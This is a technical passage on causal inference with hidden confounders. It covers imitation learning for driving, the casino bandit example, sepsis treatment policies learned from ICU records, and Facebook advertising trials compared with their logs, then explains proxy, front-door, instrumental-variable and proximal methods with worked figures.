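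They changed the program so that it ignored traffic and traffic lights outside the student's view. The student sees posted speed limits only occasionally, so they also capped the program's speed at that of the surrounding traffic instead of having it rely on the posted limits alone. Then they collected a new dataset of the same size on the same roads and retrained the same student. The student's driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route it completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

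| Benchmark | Student of the original program | Student of the restricted program |
|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 m) | 83.6 | 84.9 |

The restricted program drove about as well as the original. Both scored 73 on the first benchmark, and on the second the restricted program scored 96.8 and the original 97.0. So the student's improvement didn't come from having a more skilful teacher.

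The student may have improved because its new teacher was more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues also made the teacher brake near visible hazards even when it doesn't predict a collision, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when it turns across traffic. A student that makes small errors would probably benefit from copying larger safety margins even if it could see everything its teacher saw. The gain of 11.5 points on the longer routes reflects all the changes together, so it doesn't isolate the harm from hidden common causes.

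In another change, Nguyen and colleagues gave the student more information instead of giving the teacher less. The teacher follows a detailed route, but the student had been receiving only one target point at a time. An improved student's scores rose from 40.7 to 42.1 and from 87.3 to 89.3 when it was shown the previous, current and next points. Nguyen and colleagues also changed when the student moves on to the next point, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the extra information either.

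Their best student, with more data and better sensors, reached 62 on the longer routes, 11 points behind the program. They attribute the remaining gap largely to errors that build up as the student drifts into situations its teacher never encountered. They leave open whether the approach extends to human demonstrators. Designers can make a program ignore an indicator, but a log of human driving already includes the drivers' reactions to the indicators they saw.

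### Scaling up to long tasks

The sequential criterion is hard to apply to long tasks because the number of variables to consider grows with every step. Tagor and colleagues made it practical in 2026 for tasks of a thousand steps or more. They assume that no variable directly influences anything more than k steps later and that the causal diagram looks the same at every step. An engineer can then solve the problem once for a short stretch and reuse the solution throughout the task. In the larger of their ant mazes, using one to ten steps of history worked best, while using none or 100 steps generally did worse.

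The researchers' simulated four-legged robots, described in the previous section, failed when they relied on a compass that wind deflected. The researchers also tested a humanoid robot with a vibration sensor that hidden tremors disturbed. The table gives success rates after the hidden conditions changed. The last two columns are for robots that ignored the misleading sensor.

| Task | Demonstrator | Plain copying with the sensor | Plain copying without it | Best method without it |
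|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Choosing the right inputs made a large difference in the first task and a smaller one in the second. The last row is not very informative because even the demonstrator seldom reached the goal. The gap between the last two columns arises because, even without a misleading sensor, plain copying lets small errors accumulate until the robot is somewhere the demonstrations don't cover. The better methods also let the robot practise and learn which actions lead to better results over the long run.

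During training, while the wind and tremors behaved as they had in the demonstrations, robots with and without the misleading sensor earned similar rewards, and those with it sometimes seemed better. An engineer would have noticed the problem only by changing the hidden conditions. The tail-light failure would be easier to catch, since a car that can't detect the light starts making mistakes as soon as it drives behind real cars, even if traffic hasn't changed.

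Tagor and colleagues' method, like the criteria it builds on, needs the causal diagram as an input. They knew that the compass was misleading because they had designed the environments themselves. An engineer with a driving log would have to use knowledge of traffic to decide, for instance, whether a neighbouring car's braking is a useful proxy for a hidden light or would let the weather influence the imitator's decisions.

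## How large the error is in real logs

Most of the error figures in the driving examples come from invented models that specify the true effect of an action. To measure the error in a real log, an analyst has to learn the true effect some other way, usually from a randomised trial.

### What randomising does

Choosing the action at random removes the arrow from U into A, and with it the back-door path, so in a trial the hidden conditions differ between the actions only by chance. This holds even if nobody measures U or suspects that it exists. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, note that this was the statistician R. A. Fisher's original reason for randomising.

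A trial estimates P(Y | do(A=a)), and a log estimates P(Y | A=a). If the recorded state accounts for every common cause, the two should agree within each state, apart from chance. A difference larger than chance would explain shows a hidden common cause, provided that the trial and log cover the same kinds of people or vehicles under the same conditions and count outcomes the same way. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no hidden cause, since the effects of two hidden causes can cancel out.

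The trial can be much smaller than the log. If a controller in the noisy highway model tossed a coin to decide whether to slow in each of 200 encounters, the measured difference in lane-change rates would be near zero, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between that result and the 56-point difference in the log.

### A casino that passes inspection

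Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl illustrate the comparison with an invented casino that has two new slot machines. The casino has learned that two things together predict which machine a gambler will choose: whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking. It sets the payout rates to exploit this. The four combinations are equally common.

| Hidden conditions | Gambler's own choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
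|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

In every row, gamblers choose the machine that pays out less often. On either machine, they win 10% or 20% of the time, an average of 15%. If a coin toss picks the machine, all four rows count equally and each machine pays out 30% of the time.

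The law in this story requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors send random players to random machines, measure 30% and approve the casino, although its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time. An analyst with only the log would correctly conclude that neither machine is better on average, but would underestimate how often a randomly assigned player wins.

In a second version of the casino, with different payout rates, the ranking in the log is also wrong. Machine 1 pays 40% in the log and machine 2 pays 15%, but under random play machine 1 pays 35% and machine 2 pays 37.5%.

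The log is still useful alongside the trial. In the first version, half of the players whom the inspectors send to machine 1 would have chosen it anyway, and in the log such players win 15% of the time. Since the overall rate is 30%, the other half must win 45% of the time. The same reasoning applies to machine 2, so a gambler who always switches away from their first choice wins 45% of the time. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that did not use the gambler's first choice ended up about 150 wins short of the best possible play, which is no better than choosing at random. An algorithm that used both the first choice and the log ended up about one win short.

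A driver-assistance system that can detect what its driver is about to do could use that intention in the same way, but a driverless car doesn't have this signal.

### Missing reasons in intensive care

Doctors in intensive care choose treatments partly for reasons that are not in the records. Several groups have trained reinforcement-learning policies on these records, hoping to improve treatment of sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure.

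Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, used records of 21,189 stays at a Boston hospital. Every four hours, their program chose one of 30 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), based on which of 200 groups the patient's condition fell into. They found that policies learned this way can be biased against aggressive treatment. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If a group mixes them with healthier patients, who receive less treatment and usually survive, the program will recommend less treatment for everyone in the group.

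The hidden common cause here is severity of illness, and some of it was hidden only because the program's designers had reduced each record to one of 200 groups. Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by forming the groups with more weight on measurements that correlate with treatment and outcome. Patients with and without septic shock in the same group then had more similar doses, which suggests that the groups captured more of what the doctors were responding to, though some differences remained.

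The policy rejected 69.9% of the doctors' logged decisions as inferior, with 99% confidence. That confidence level accounts only for chance variation between patients, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reveal biases in the data. They add that doctors with more information than the program has will probably get better results, even if the program's calculations favour its policy.

Records capture severity at least in part, but they often don't label the switch to comfort care, when doctors stop trying to prolong a patient's life. Doctors then withdraw vasopressors from a very ill patient, and the record contains only a falling dose and a worsening condition, as if the doctors had judged that less of the drug was the right treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) cites a review in which the share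 of intensive-care deaths involving withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%.

Ren and Liao audited two policies they had trained on records from the same hospital. MedDT learned to predict the doctors' next dose from the patient's condition, the earlier doses and the reward still to come. HCT-RL didn't receive the earlier doses, and its training combined imitation with an estimate of each dose's value. MedDT scored better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 versus 63.4).

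For the main audit, Ren and Liao set every patient's lactate in the test records to each of 15 levels, from low to very high, and left everything else unchanged. Lactate builds up in the blood during septic shock, and clinical guidelines call for more treatment as it rises. HCT-RL's average treatment, combining fluids and vasopressors, rose steadily by about 10%, while MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels before partly recovering. In newer records from the same hospital, MedDT also recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

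Ren and Liao conclude that MedDT had learned to imitate the withdrawal of care, but their evidence is indirect. Without a comfort-care label, they couldn't check whether the pattern disappears when the training data exclude those patients. A patient with very high lactate and otherwise unchanged readings may also be unlike anyone in the records. The lactate results come from one training run of each policy, and the policies differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the earlier doses caused the pattern. Withholding those doses from a policy also doesn't remove the hidden cause, since the switch to comfort care still influenced the doses that HCT-RL learned from.

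Severity and comfort care would bias a regression of survival on vasopressor dose in opposite directions. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, which makes vasopressors look harmful. Comfort care makes them look more helpful than they are, because patients whose treatment is withdrawn get low doses and usually die. We can't tell from the records alone which bias is larger. In either case, a model trained to imitate the clinicians learns to withdraw treatment as they did.

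None of these findings comes from a trial of the policies, and both groups say that policies like these would need testing on patients. Liu and colleagues infer the bias from how doctors treat sicker patients, and Ren and Liao measure departures from clinical guidelines. The 15% fall is a change in a program's recommendations, so it doesn't measure the error in any estimated effect.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, relied on correlations within the log. They used 47,144 stays to train one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths. Patients were less likely to die if their doctors' doses resembled the second policy's (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more likely to die if the doses resembled the pain-only policy's (0.12). Unrecorded differences in severity could produce both correlations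 even if the two policies worked equally well.

### Advertising trials and their logs

Advertising provides a much better test, because Facebook has run hundreds of randomised trials, each with a log of the same people over the same weeks. An advertiser picks a target audience, and Facebook randomly assigns its members to a test group or a control group. Nobody in the control group sees the campaign. Whether someone in the test group sees it depends on how often they visit Facebook, what other advertisers bid and how likely they are to respond, as predicted by Facebook's software.

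Researchers can therefore ignore the control group, estimate the effect by comparing people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't, and compare that estimate with the trial's result. Seeing the ad is the action A, and buying the product is the outcome Y. Possible hidden common causes include an existing interest in the product and spending a lot of time online.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) did this for 15 American campaigns from 2015. Study 4 was a retailer's campaign with 25.5 million people. In the trial, 0.045% of the test group and 0.033% of the control group bought something. (For confidentiality, the paper multiplies all purchase rates by an undisclosed constant, which doesn't affect their ratios.) Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so the difference of 0.012 percentage points between the groups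 corresponds to 0.033 points among people who saw it. Their purchase rate was 0.079%, and without the ad it would have been 0.046%. The lift, which is the increase relative to what would have happened anyway, was 73%, calculated from the unrounded rates.

Gordon and colleagues then tried six methods on the log. The simplest matched people on age and gender. The other five used matching, weighting, regression or a combination of these, with up to four sets of variables covering Facebook use, neighbourhood, activity and a score that Facebook computes from its own data. The table shows estimated lifts in purchases for four campaigns.

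| Campaign | Trial | Raw comparison | Matching on age and gender | Five methods with all variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 222% | 37% to 100% |
| Study 1 | 30% | 217% | 116% | 49% to 94% |
| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 3,414% | 1,306% to 1,724% |
| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | 26% | −14% to −12% |

In Study 4, one method gave 74%, almost exactly the trial's figure. But the trial's figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 103%. Without the trial, an analyst could not have known which of the five estimates to trust. In Study 1, the two closest estimates did not differ significantly from the trial's.

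Estimates of lift from the Study 9 log were several hundred times too high, whichever adjustment was used. Only 6.6% of the test group saw that campaign, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that the software had selected the people most likely to respond. In Study 15, adjusting for more variables turned an overestimate into an apparent fall in purchases.

Fourteen of the campaigns measured purchases, and in seven of them the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. The estimates were closer for registrations and page views. In Study 5, for example, three of the methods estimated a lift in registrations of 728% to 772%, compared with 893% in the trial. People who haven't seen an ad rarely find its registration page on their own, even if they're interested in the product, so that hidden interest can't bias the comparison much.

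### Five thousand variables

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments from 2019 and 2020 and more than 5,000 recorded variables. Both of their methods use a neural network to estimate each person's chance of seeing the ad. Matching compares people whose chances are similar. Double machine learning also predicts each person's outcome and combines the two predictions so that small errors in either have less effect on the result. Most experiments measured several outcomes, giving 1,673 comparisons. The table shows median lifts.

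| Outcome | Trials | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The journal version of *Close Enough?* (2023) reports median errors of 115, 107 and 62 percentage points for the three kinds of outcome, several times the median lifts.

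Most of the errors were overestimates, but not all. Gordon and colleagues sorted the final-step outcomes into ten groups by their lift in the trial. In nine of the groups, at least a quarter of the machine-learning estimates were negative, which would mean the ads had put customers off.

Double machine learning gave a result statistically indistinguishable from the trial's in 25% of comparisons, and matching did so in 11%. Some of these agreements may reflect wide margins of error more than accuracy. Double machine learning still came closer to the trial than the raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the error in more than half of them. Both methods did worse for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser.

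Gordon and colleagues blame the error more on the data than on the methods. An auction decides which ad each person sees, using predictions that Facebook's software keeps updating. Facebook doesn't keep all the inputs to each auction, and many of the researchers' variables came from a snapshot taken on the Sunday before the campaign.

Missing variables can't explain the whole error. Both methods adjust for the same recorded variables and estimate the same quantity, so with unlimited data and perfect models they would give the same wrong answer. But their median lifts differ by a factor of two to three, and that difference must come from estimation.

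A platform that has run many trials can use them to correct the log's figures for other campaigns. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 trials to predict a campaign's effect from features such as its budget, its click rate and the number of purchases that followed a click. For campaigns outside the training data, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's standard count of conversions after a click. For advertisers absent from the training data, the predictions explained 72%. The hidden common causes remain, but the model learns how much they tend to distort the figures. It needs many trials to learn this, and training on only 50 reduced the 88% to 37%.

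### From advertisements to driving

These error sizes don't apply to driving. The median ad in the 663 experiments raised final-step outcomes by 0.02 percentage points among the people who saw it, so even a weak hidden common cause could produce an error many times larger than the effect. Hard braking has a direct physical effect on whether a car stops in time, so a regression estimate from a driving log could be off by several percentage points and still have the right sign.

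Ad software and drivers both choose actions by predicting the outcome. The software shows ads to people who are likely to buy, and drivers brake when a collision seems likely. This tends to link the action strongly to the hidden conditions, so there is no reason to assume that the bias in driving logs is small.

The Facebook results also show the limits of a common check, whether the groups being compared look alike on the recorded variables. In all 15 of the earlier campaigns, Gordon and colleagues matched people so that those who had seen the ad closely resembled those who hadn't. The groups passed this check both in Study 4, where some estimates were close to the trial's, and in Study 9, where they were far off. Similarly, an engineer may find that encounters with and without slowing match on speed, distance and lane, but they may still differ on indicator lights.

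In a separate analysis, Gordon and colleagues calculated how informative an extra variable would have to be to remove the remaining error. For Study 4, a variable about as informative as the neighbourhood data would have been enough. For some other campaigns, it would have had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined. A camera that reads indicators might be that informative about a follower's slowing, but no one can confirm this from highway logs without a matching trial.

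Road trials on this scale would be hard to run, since engineers can't forbid a randomly chosen tenth of drivers from braking in an emergency. The closest results in driving come from more artificial settings, such as LEAD's simulator and the Swedish researchers' video experiment, and can't be compared directly with a road log.

An automated car could randomise between two safe actions, such as easing off slightly or holding its speed when the car ahead is far away. Engineers could then compare the results with what happened after human drivers did the same things in similar recorded situations. If the bias were as large as in the highway model, a few hundred encounters would be enough to detect it. Such a trial wouldn't measure the bias in dangerous situations, where drivers may depend most on things the log omits. Lead drivers might also respond differently to a car they recognise as automated.

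## Recovering the effect without the missing variable

An analyst can sometimes calculate the effect of an action without a trial, even when the log lacks the hidden common cause. The log must contain something else that compensates for the missing variable, such as an imperfect reading of the indicator light or a reason for slowing that has nothing to do with the light. The noisy highway model is a convenient test because the true effect is known. Slowing has no effect on lane changes, which happen in 27.5% of encounters either way, but a naive regression gives an effect of 56 percentage points.

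### A detector with known error rates

Suppose a roadside camera reads the lead car's indicator and is right 90% of the time, whether the light is on or off. An analyst who treated this reading, W, as the light itself would still find a spurious effect of 32 points. An analyst who knows the camera's error rate can remove this remaining effect.

In 19.475% of encounters, the follower slows, the lead car changes lane and the camera reads "on". In another 2.475%, the cars do the same and the camera reads "off". Each figure mixes encounters in which the light really was on with encounters in which it was off:

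$$\begin{pmatrix}0.19475\\0.02475\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p_{\text{on}}\\p_{\text{off}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Inverting the matrix recovers the true shares:

$$\begin{pmatrix}p_{\text{on}}\\p_{\text{off}}\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.8}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.1\\-0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.19475\\0.02475\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.216\\0.0035\end{pmatrix}.$$

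The analyst repeats this for the other three combinations of slowing and lane change. This produces the table that the log would have contained if it had recorded the light. Applying the adjustment formula to that table gives 27.5% for both actions. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, credit this matrix adjustment to Greenland and Lash.

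The method assumes that the camera's errors depend only on the light, which may not hold on a road. A follower who hasn't slowed may be close enough to block the camera's view of the lead car's lamps, making the errors depend on the action. Software that guesses whether a car is signalling from its sideways drift makes errors that depend on the outcome. Inferring traffic signals from vehicles' movements causes a similar problem.

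The analyst also needs the right error rate for the camera. If the analyst assumes the camera is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 90%, a spurious effect of 22 points remains. If the analyst assumes 85%, the calculated share for slowing and lane change with the light off is −1.2%, which is impossible, so the analyst would notice the mistake. Overrating the camera doesn't produce a negative share here, so that mistake is harder to notice.

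A poor detector also magnifies chance errors. With 90% accuracy, an error in the difference between the two logged shares grows by a quarter, because the calculation divides by 0.8. With 60% accuracy, it becomes five times as large, and at 50% the matrix has no inverse.

*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) gives general conditions for this approach. If the hidden cause has a finite number of values, the detector needs at least as many possible readings, and the matrix of error rates must have full column rank, meaning that no value's pattern of readings is a weighted sum of the others'. For continuous quantities, it is enough that the reading is a one-to-one function of the hidden cause, plus independent noise of a suitable kind, such as normal, Laplace or gamma noise. A sensor that measures how far a car is from the middle of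 its lane, but not on which side, fails the one-to-one condition.

### Etesami and Geiger's equation

The general form comes from Etesami and Geiger:

$$P(y,a,w)=\sum_u P(w\mid u)\,P(y,a,u).$$

Here u is the true state of the traffic, including the light, and w is the logged reading of it. The left-hand side comes from the log. An engineer measures P(w | u) by testing the sensors or derives it from their physics. Solving for P(y,a,u) and dividing by P(a,u) gives P(y | a,u), which an automated car needs if its own sensors can detect the light.

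A drone that can't see indicators records the same reading whether the light is on or off, so the log determines only the sum of the two unknowns. Slowing and lane change occur together in 21.95% of encounters, and the light could have been on in any part of that 21.95%, from none to all. Etesami and Geiger's first algorithm finds the corners of the set of solutions, which here are (21.95%, 0) and (0, 21.95%). Every solution is a weighted average of the two. A camera that detects flashing but can't tell left from right would determine the share of encounters with no signal, leaving only the split between left and right unknown.

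Their second algorithm handles continuous quantities with straight-line relationships. Random sensor noise increases the variance of the reading but leaves its covariances with the action and outcome unchanged. So the algorithm subtracts the known noise variance, σ², and then applies the usual regression formula. With a single hidden quantity, the effect of the action is

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,A)\,[\mathrm{Var}(W)-\sigma^2]-\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W)\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)\,[\mathrm{Var}(W)-\sigma^2]-\mathrm{Cov}(A,W)^2}.$$

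Etesami and Geiger tested this on highD. They took pairs of cars in the same lane, less than 50 metres apart and travelling at 80 km/h or more. The action was the front car's acceleration, and the outcome was the rear car's acceleration 1.5 seconds later. The state consisted of the distance, the speeds and the rear car's acceleration. To simulate a poor sensor, they transformed the state with a random matrix and added noise. They then compared the algorithm with a simpler method that averages over the readings each state tends to produce. The algorithm's estimates varied more, but its predictions were more accurate given enough data (they used up to 20,000 examples).

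This shows that the correction works on realistic traffic when the engineer knows the noise exactly. It doesn't test the indicator problem, since highD doesn't record the lights. The test's ground truth was itself a prediction from the complete highD state, and that prediction would be confounded if both drivers were braking for a queue outside the frame.

In a simulated version of the indicator scene, Etesami and Geiger tried to recover the driver's policy from a log that omitted the light. Many policies satisfied the equations, so they added a criterion based on knowledge from outside the log about how drivers respond to a lit indicator.

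### An intermediate step in the log

If the log lacks any reading of the light, it may still record how the action produces its effect. Suppose that slowing influences the lead driver only by opening a gap, M, and that the size of the gap depends on nothing else that is linked to the light. The analyst can then estimate the effect in two stages. The first is the effect of slowing on the gap, which has no open back-door path. The second is the effect of the gap on lane changes. Its back-door path, M ← A ← U → Y, runs through the recorded action, so comparing encounters with the same action blocks it. Combining the stages gives the front-door formula,

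$$P(y\mid do(a))=\sum_m P(m\mid a)\sum_{a'}P(y\mid m,a')\,P(a').$$

Zhang and colleagues give an example with variables that are 0 or 1. As before, ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The model is

$$A=U\oplus N,\qquad M=A\oplus E,\qquad Y=M\oplus U,$$

where U and N are each 1 with probability 0.9 and E is 1 with probability 0.1, all independently. In the log, the outcome is good (Y = 1) in 89% of entries with action 0 and 50% of those with action 1. The front-door calculation starts from the following rates of good outcomes.

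| | M = 0 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 (82% of the log) | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Action 1 (18% of the log) | 50% | 50% |
| Average, weighted 82 to 18 | 90% | 10% |

Action 0 leads to M = 0 in 90% of cases, so setting the action to 0 from outside gives a good outcome with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Action 1 leads to M = 0 in 10% of cases, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The true difference is 64 percentage points, compared with 39 in the log.

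The intermediate step can be as complicated as an image. Zhang and colleagues replaced a 0-or-1 intermediate variable with pictures of handwritten digits and trained neural networks to reproduce the log. They then used the model to find a policy whose results matched the demonstrator's. The distance between the two distributions of scores was 0.063, compared with 0.190 for plain copying. The causal diagram makes the relevant effect identifiable, so Xia and colleagues' warning about neural networks fitted to logs doesn't apply here.

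In the highway model, the front-door formula correctly gives zero if the gap depends only on whether the follower slows. Real gaps also depend on the lead car, because a driver who has just signalled may speed up to join the faster lane. Suppose a large gap opens in 60% of encounters when the follower slows and 10% when it doesn't, and that signalling adds 30 percentage points to each figure. The formula then gives an effect of 11 points, although the true effect is zero.

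The formula also fails if the lead driver responds to something besides the gap, such as seeing the follower's bonnet dip in the mirror. It also requires entries in which the action or the intermediate step occurs without the other. If slowing always opened a large gap and nothing else did, the log would contain no encounters in which the gap was large but the follower hadn't slowed.

### A randomly issued prompt

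Engineers could fit cars with a device that sometimes asks the driver to slow. A prompt issued by coin toss is an instrument. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, list the conditions an instrument must meet:

- **Relevance.** The prompt changes how often followers slow.
- **Exclusion.** It has no influence on the lane change except through the slowing.
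- **Exogeneity.** It is independent of the hidden common cause.

Write Z = 1 for a prompt and Z = 0 for none. Taking averages in the straight-line model Y = α + βA + γU + ε gives

$$E[Y\mid Z{=}1]-E[Y\mid Z{=}0]=\beta\,\bigl(E[A\mid Z{=}1]-E[A\mid Z{=}0]\bigr)+\gamma\,\bigl(E[U\mid Z{=}1]-E[U\mid Z{=}0]\bigr).$$

The last bracket is zero because the coin toss has nothing to do with the light. Dividing by the change in the action leaves the ratio estimator,

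$$\beta=\frac{E[Y\mid Z{=}1]-E[Y\mid Z{=}0]}{E[A\mid Z{=}1]-E[A\mid Z{=}0]}.$$

Suppose the prompt raises the share of followers who slow from 90% to 95% when the light is on and from 10% to 50% when it is off. Overall, 63.5% of followers slow with a prompt and 34% without one. The lead car changes lane in 27.5% of encounters in both groups, so the difference in lane changes divided by the difference in slowing is 0/0.295, or zero. If slowing did raise lane changes by 20 points, the two groups would differ by 5.9 points, and the ratio would be 5.9/0.295, or 20 points. An analyst can compute this ratio without knowing that the light exists.

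With several instruments or continuous variables, analysts use two-stage least squares. They first predict the action from the instruments, then regress the outcome on the predicted action.

The division makes the method sensitive to weak instruments. With 2,000 encounters, half of them prompted, the difference in lane-change rates has a standard error of about 2 points, which the division raises to 7 points in the estimated effect. If drivers mostly ignored the prompt and it changed slowing by only 5 points, the standard error would be 40 points. The division also magnifies any breach of exclusion. If the beep makes some followers move over within their lane, and this alone changes the lane-change rate by 2 points, the estimate will be off by 7 points.

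Even a valid instrument can estimate a different effect from the one the engineer wants. The derivation holds only if slowing has the same effect in every encounter. Suppose instead that lead drivers who have signalled pull out 80% of the time if the follower slows and 30% if it doesn't, while slowing makes no difference when the lead driver hasn't signalled. The true average effect is 15 percentage points, but the ratio gives 2.5, because it reflects only the encounters in which the prompt changed what the follower did. In most of those, the lead driver hadn't signalled, since followers who saw a signal were usually slowing already.

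### Earlier states as instruments

Existing driving logs seldom contain random prompts. For imitation, *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) instead uses earlier states of the vehicle to learn the demonstrator's rule despite a lasting disturbance, like the gust that corrupted a car's recorded steering in the section on imitation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a quadcopter pilot flying in a persistent wind, which affects both the craft's position and its heading.

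If each gust affects only two consecutive actions, the state just before the first of them is independent of the gust. That earlier state still helps predict the present state, so it can serve as an instrument. Here the present state has the role that slowing had above, and the pilot's action is the outcome.

Swamy and colleagues offer two ways to use it. One starts a simulator from the earlier state, generates present states that the real gust never touched, and fits the recorded actions to those. The other needs no simulator. In the form given by Zeng and colleagues, it searches for a policy π that solves

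$$\min_\pi\max_f\;E\bigl[\,2\,(A_t-\pi(S_t))\,f(S_k)-f(S_k)^2\,\bigr],$$

where S_k is the earlier state. For any given policy, the best f is the average error that the earlier state predicts. The policy wins by leaving no error that the earlier state can predict. In simulated control tasks, both methods compared favourably with plain copying.

Zeng and colleagues point out that hidden influences often last longer than two steps, as when a distracted driver misjudges several interactions in a row. When they let each disturbance affect three consecutive actions, both methods performed significantly worse. The remedy is to use a state from before the disturbance began.

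To find such a state, Zeng and colleagues propose a test. For each candidate earlier state, the test fits a rule whose average error is zero whatever that state was, then checks whether the errors are fully independent of it. Under their assumptions, a candidate passes if and only if it is a valid instrument. In linear models where all the noise is normally distributed, however, every candidate passes. On three simulated control tasks, with disturbances lasting three to seven steps, the test eventually chose correctly more than 80% of the time in every configuration. Policies based on its choice beat Swamy and colleagues' methods even when the demonstrations contained no confounding, so at least part of their advantage must have come from something other than correcting for confounding.

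On a road, each of the three conditions can fail:

| Condition | How an earlier state can break it |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Traffic changes quickly, so a state from ten seconds ago says little about the present one. |
| Exclusion | Drivers remember. Someone may hold back because of a motorcycle that was visible five seconds ago and is now in a blind spot. |
| Exogeneity | Tiredness can last for a whole journey, so no state in the log predates it. |

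Short recordings such as highD's make this worse, because they leave little history to choose from if a distraction lasts for ten seconds.

The approach also filters out the hidden influence, which is useful if that influence was a gust but harmful if it was an indicator that the driver was right to respond to. It is also hard to apply to the effect of slowing on lane changes. The follower's earlier speed predicts whether it slows, but the lead driver can see that speed in the mirror, so the speed can affect the lane change directly.

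### Two noisy readings

Matrix adjustment needs the camera's error rates. Miao and colleagues show that a second, independent reading can take their place. Proximal inference, as this approach is called, uses two proxies, here V and W, that must satisfy

$$V\perp Y\mid (U,A),\qquad W\perp (V,A)\mid U.$$

The first condition is that V gives no further information about the outcome once the light and the action are fixed. The second is that W gives no further information about V or the action once the light is fixed. Both proxies must also be related to the light.

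Suppose two roadside cameras read the indicator in the highway model. The first (W) is right 90% of the time and the second (V) 80%, with independent errors, but the analyst knows neither figure. The log contains the following rates.

| | Second camera reads "on" | Second camera reads "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Follower slows: first camera reads "on" | 85.1% | 49.3% |
| Follower slows: lane changes | 75.4% | 41.8% |
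| Follower doesn't slow: first camera reads "on" | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| Follower doesn't slow: lane changes | 17.0% | 5.9% |

Among followers who slow, the lane-change rate rises by 0.94 points for each one-point rise in the first camera's "on" rate. Over all encounters, that camera reads "on" 34% of the time. Extending the line from 49.3% down to 34% gives a lane-change rate of 27.5%. Among followers who don't slow, extending the line from 22.8% up to 34% also gives 27.5%, so the estimated effect of slowing is zero.

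The line is a simple case of a bridge function, h, which turns readings of W into predictions of the outcome. It solves

$$E[Y\mid V,A{=}a]=E[h(W,a)\mid V,A{=}a],$$

and the effect then follows by averaging over everyone: E[Y | do(a)] = E[h(W,a)]. A bridge function needn't be a probability. In this example, h is 0.894 when the first camera reads "on" and −0.044 when it reads "off".

If all the relationships are straight lines, two ordinary regressions are enough. Regress Y on V and A, with slopes α_V and α_A, and W on V and A, with slopes β_V and β_A. The effect of the action is

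$$\alpha_A-\alpha_V\,\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_V}.$$

In the discrete case, each proxy needs at least as many values as the hidden cause. For continuous variables, the corresponding condition, completeness, requires the proxies to reflect every way the hidden cause can vary. An analyst can check from the log whether V and W are related within each action, but can't check the two independence conditions, because they involve U, which the log doesn't record.

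The method can give a false effect if the two cameras tend to make errors together. Suppose low sun sometimes causes both to err, so that they are wrong together in 6% of encounters instead of the 2% expected by chance. Even if each camera's overall accuracy is unchanged, the method then gives a spurious effect of 25 points. That is less than half the naive error, but an analyst who thought the problem was solved could easily act on it.

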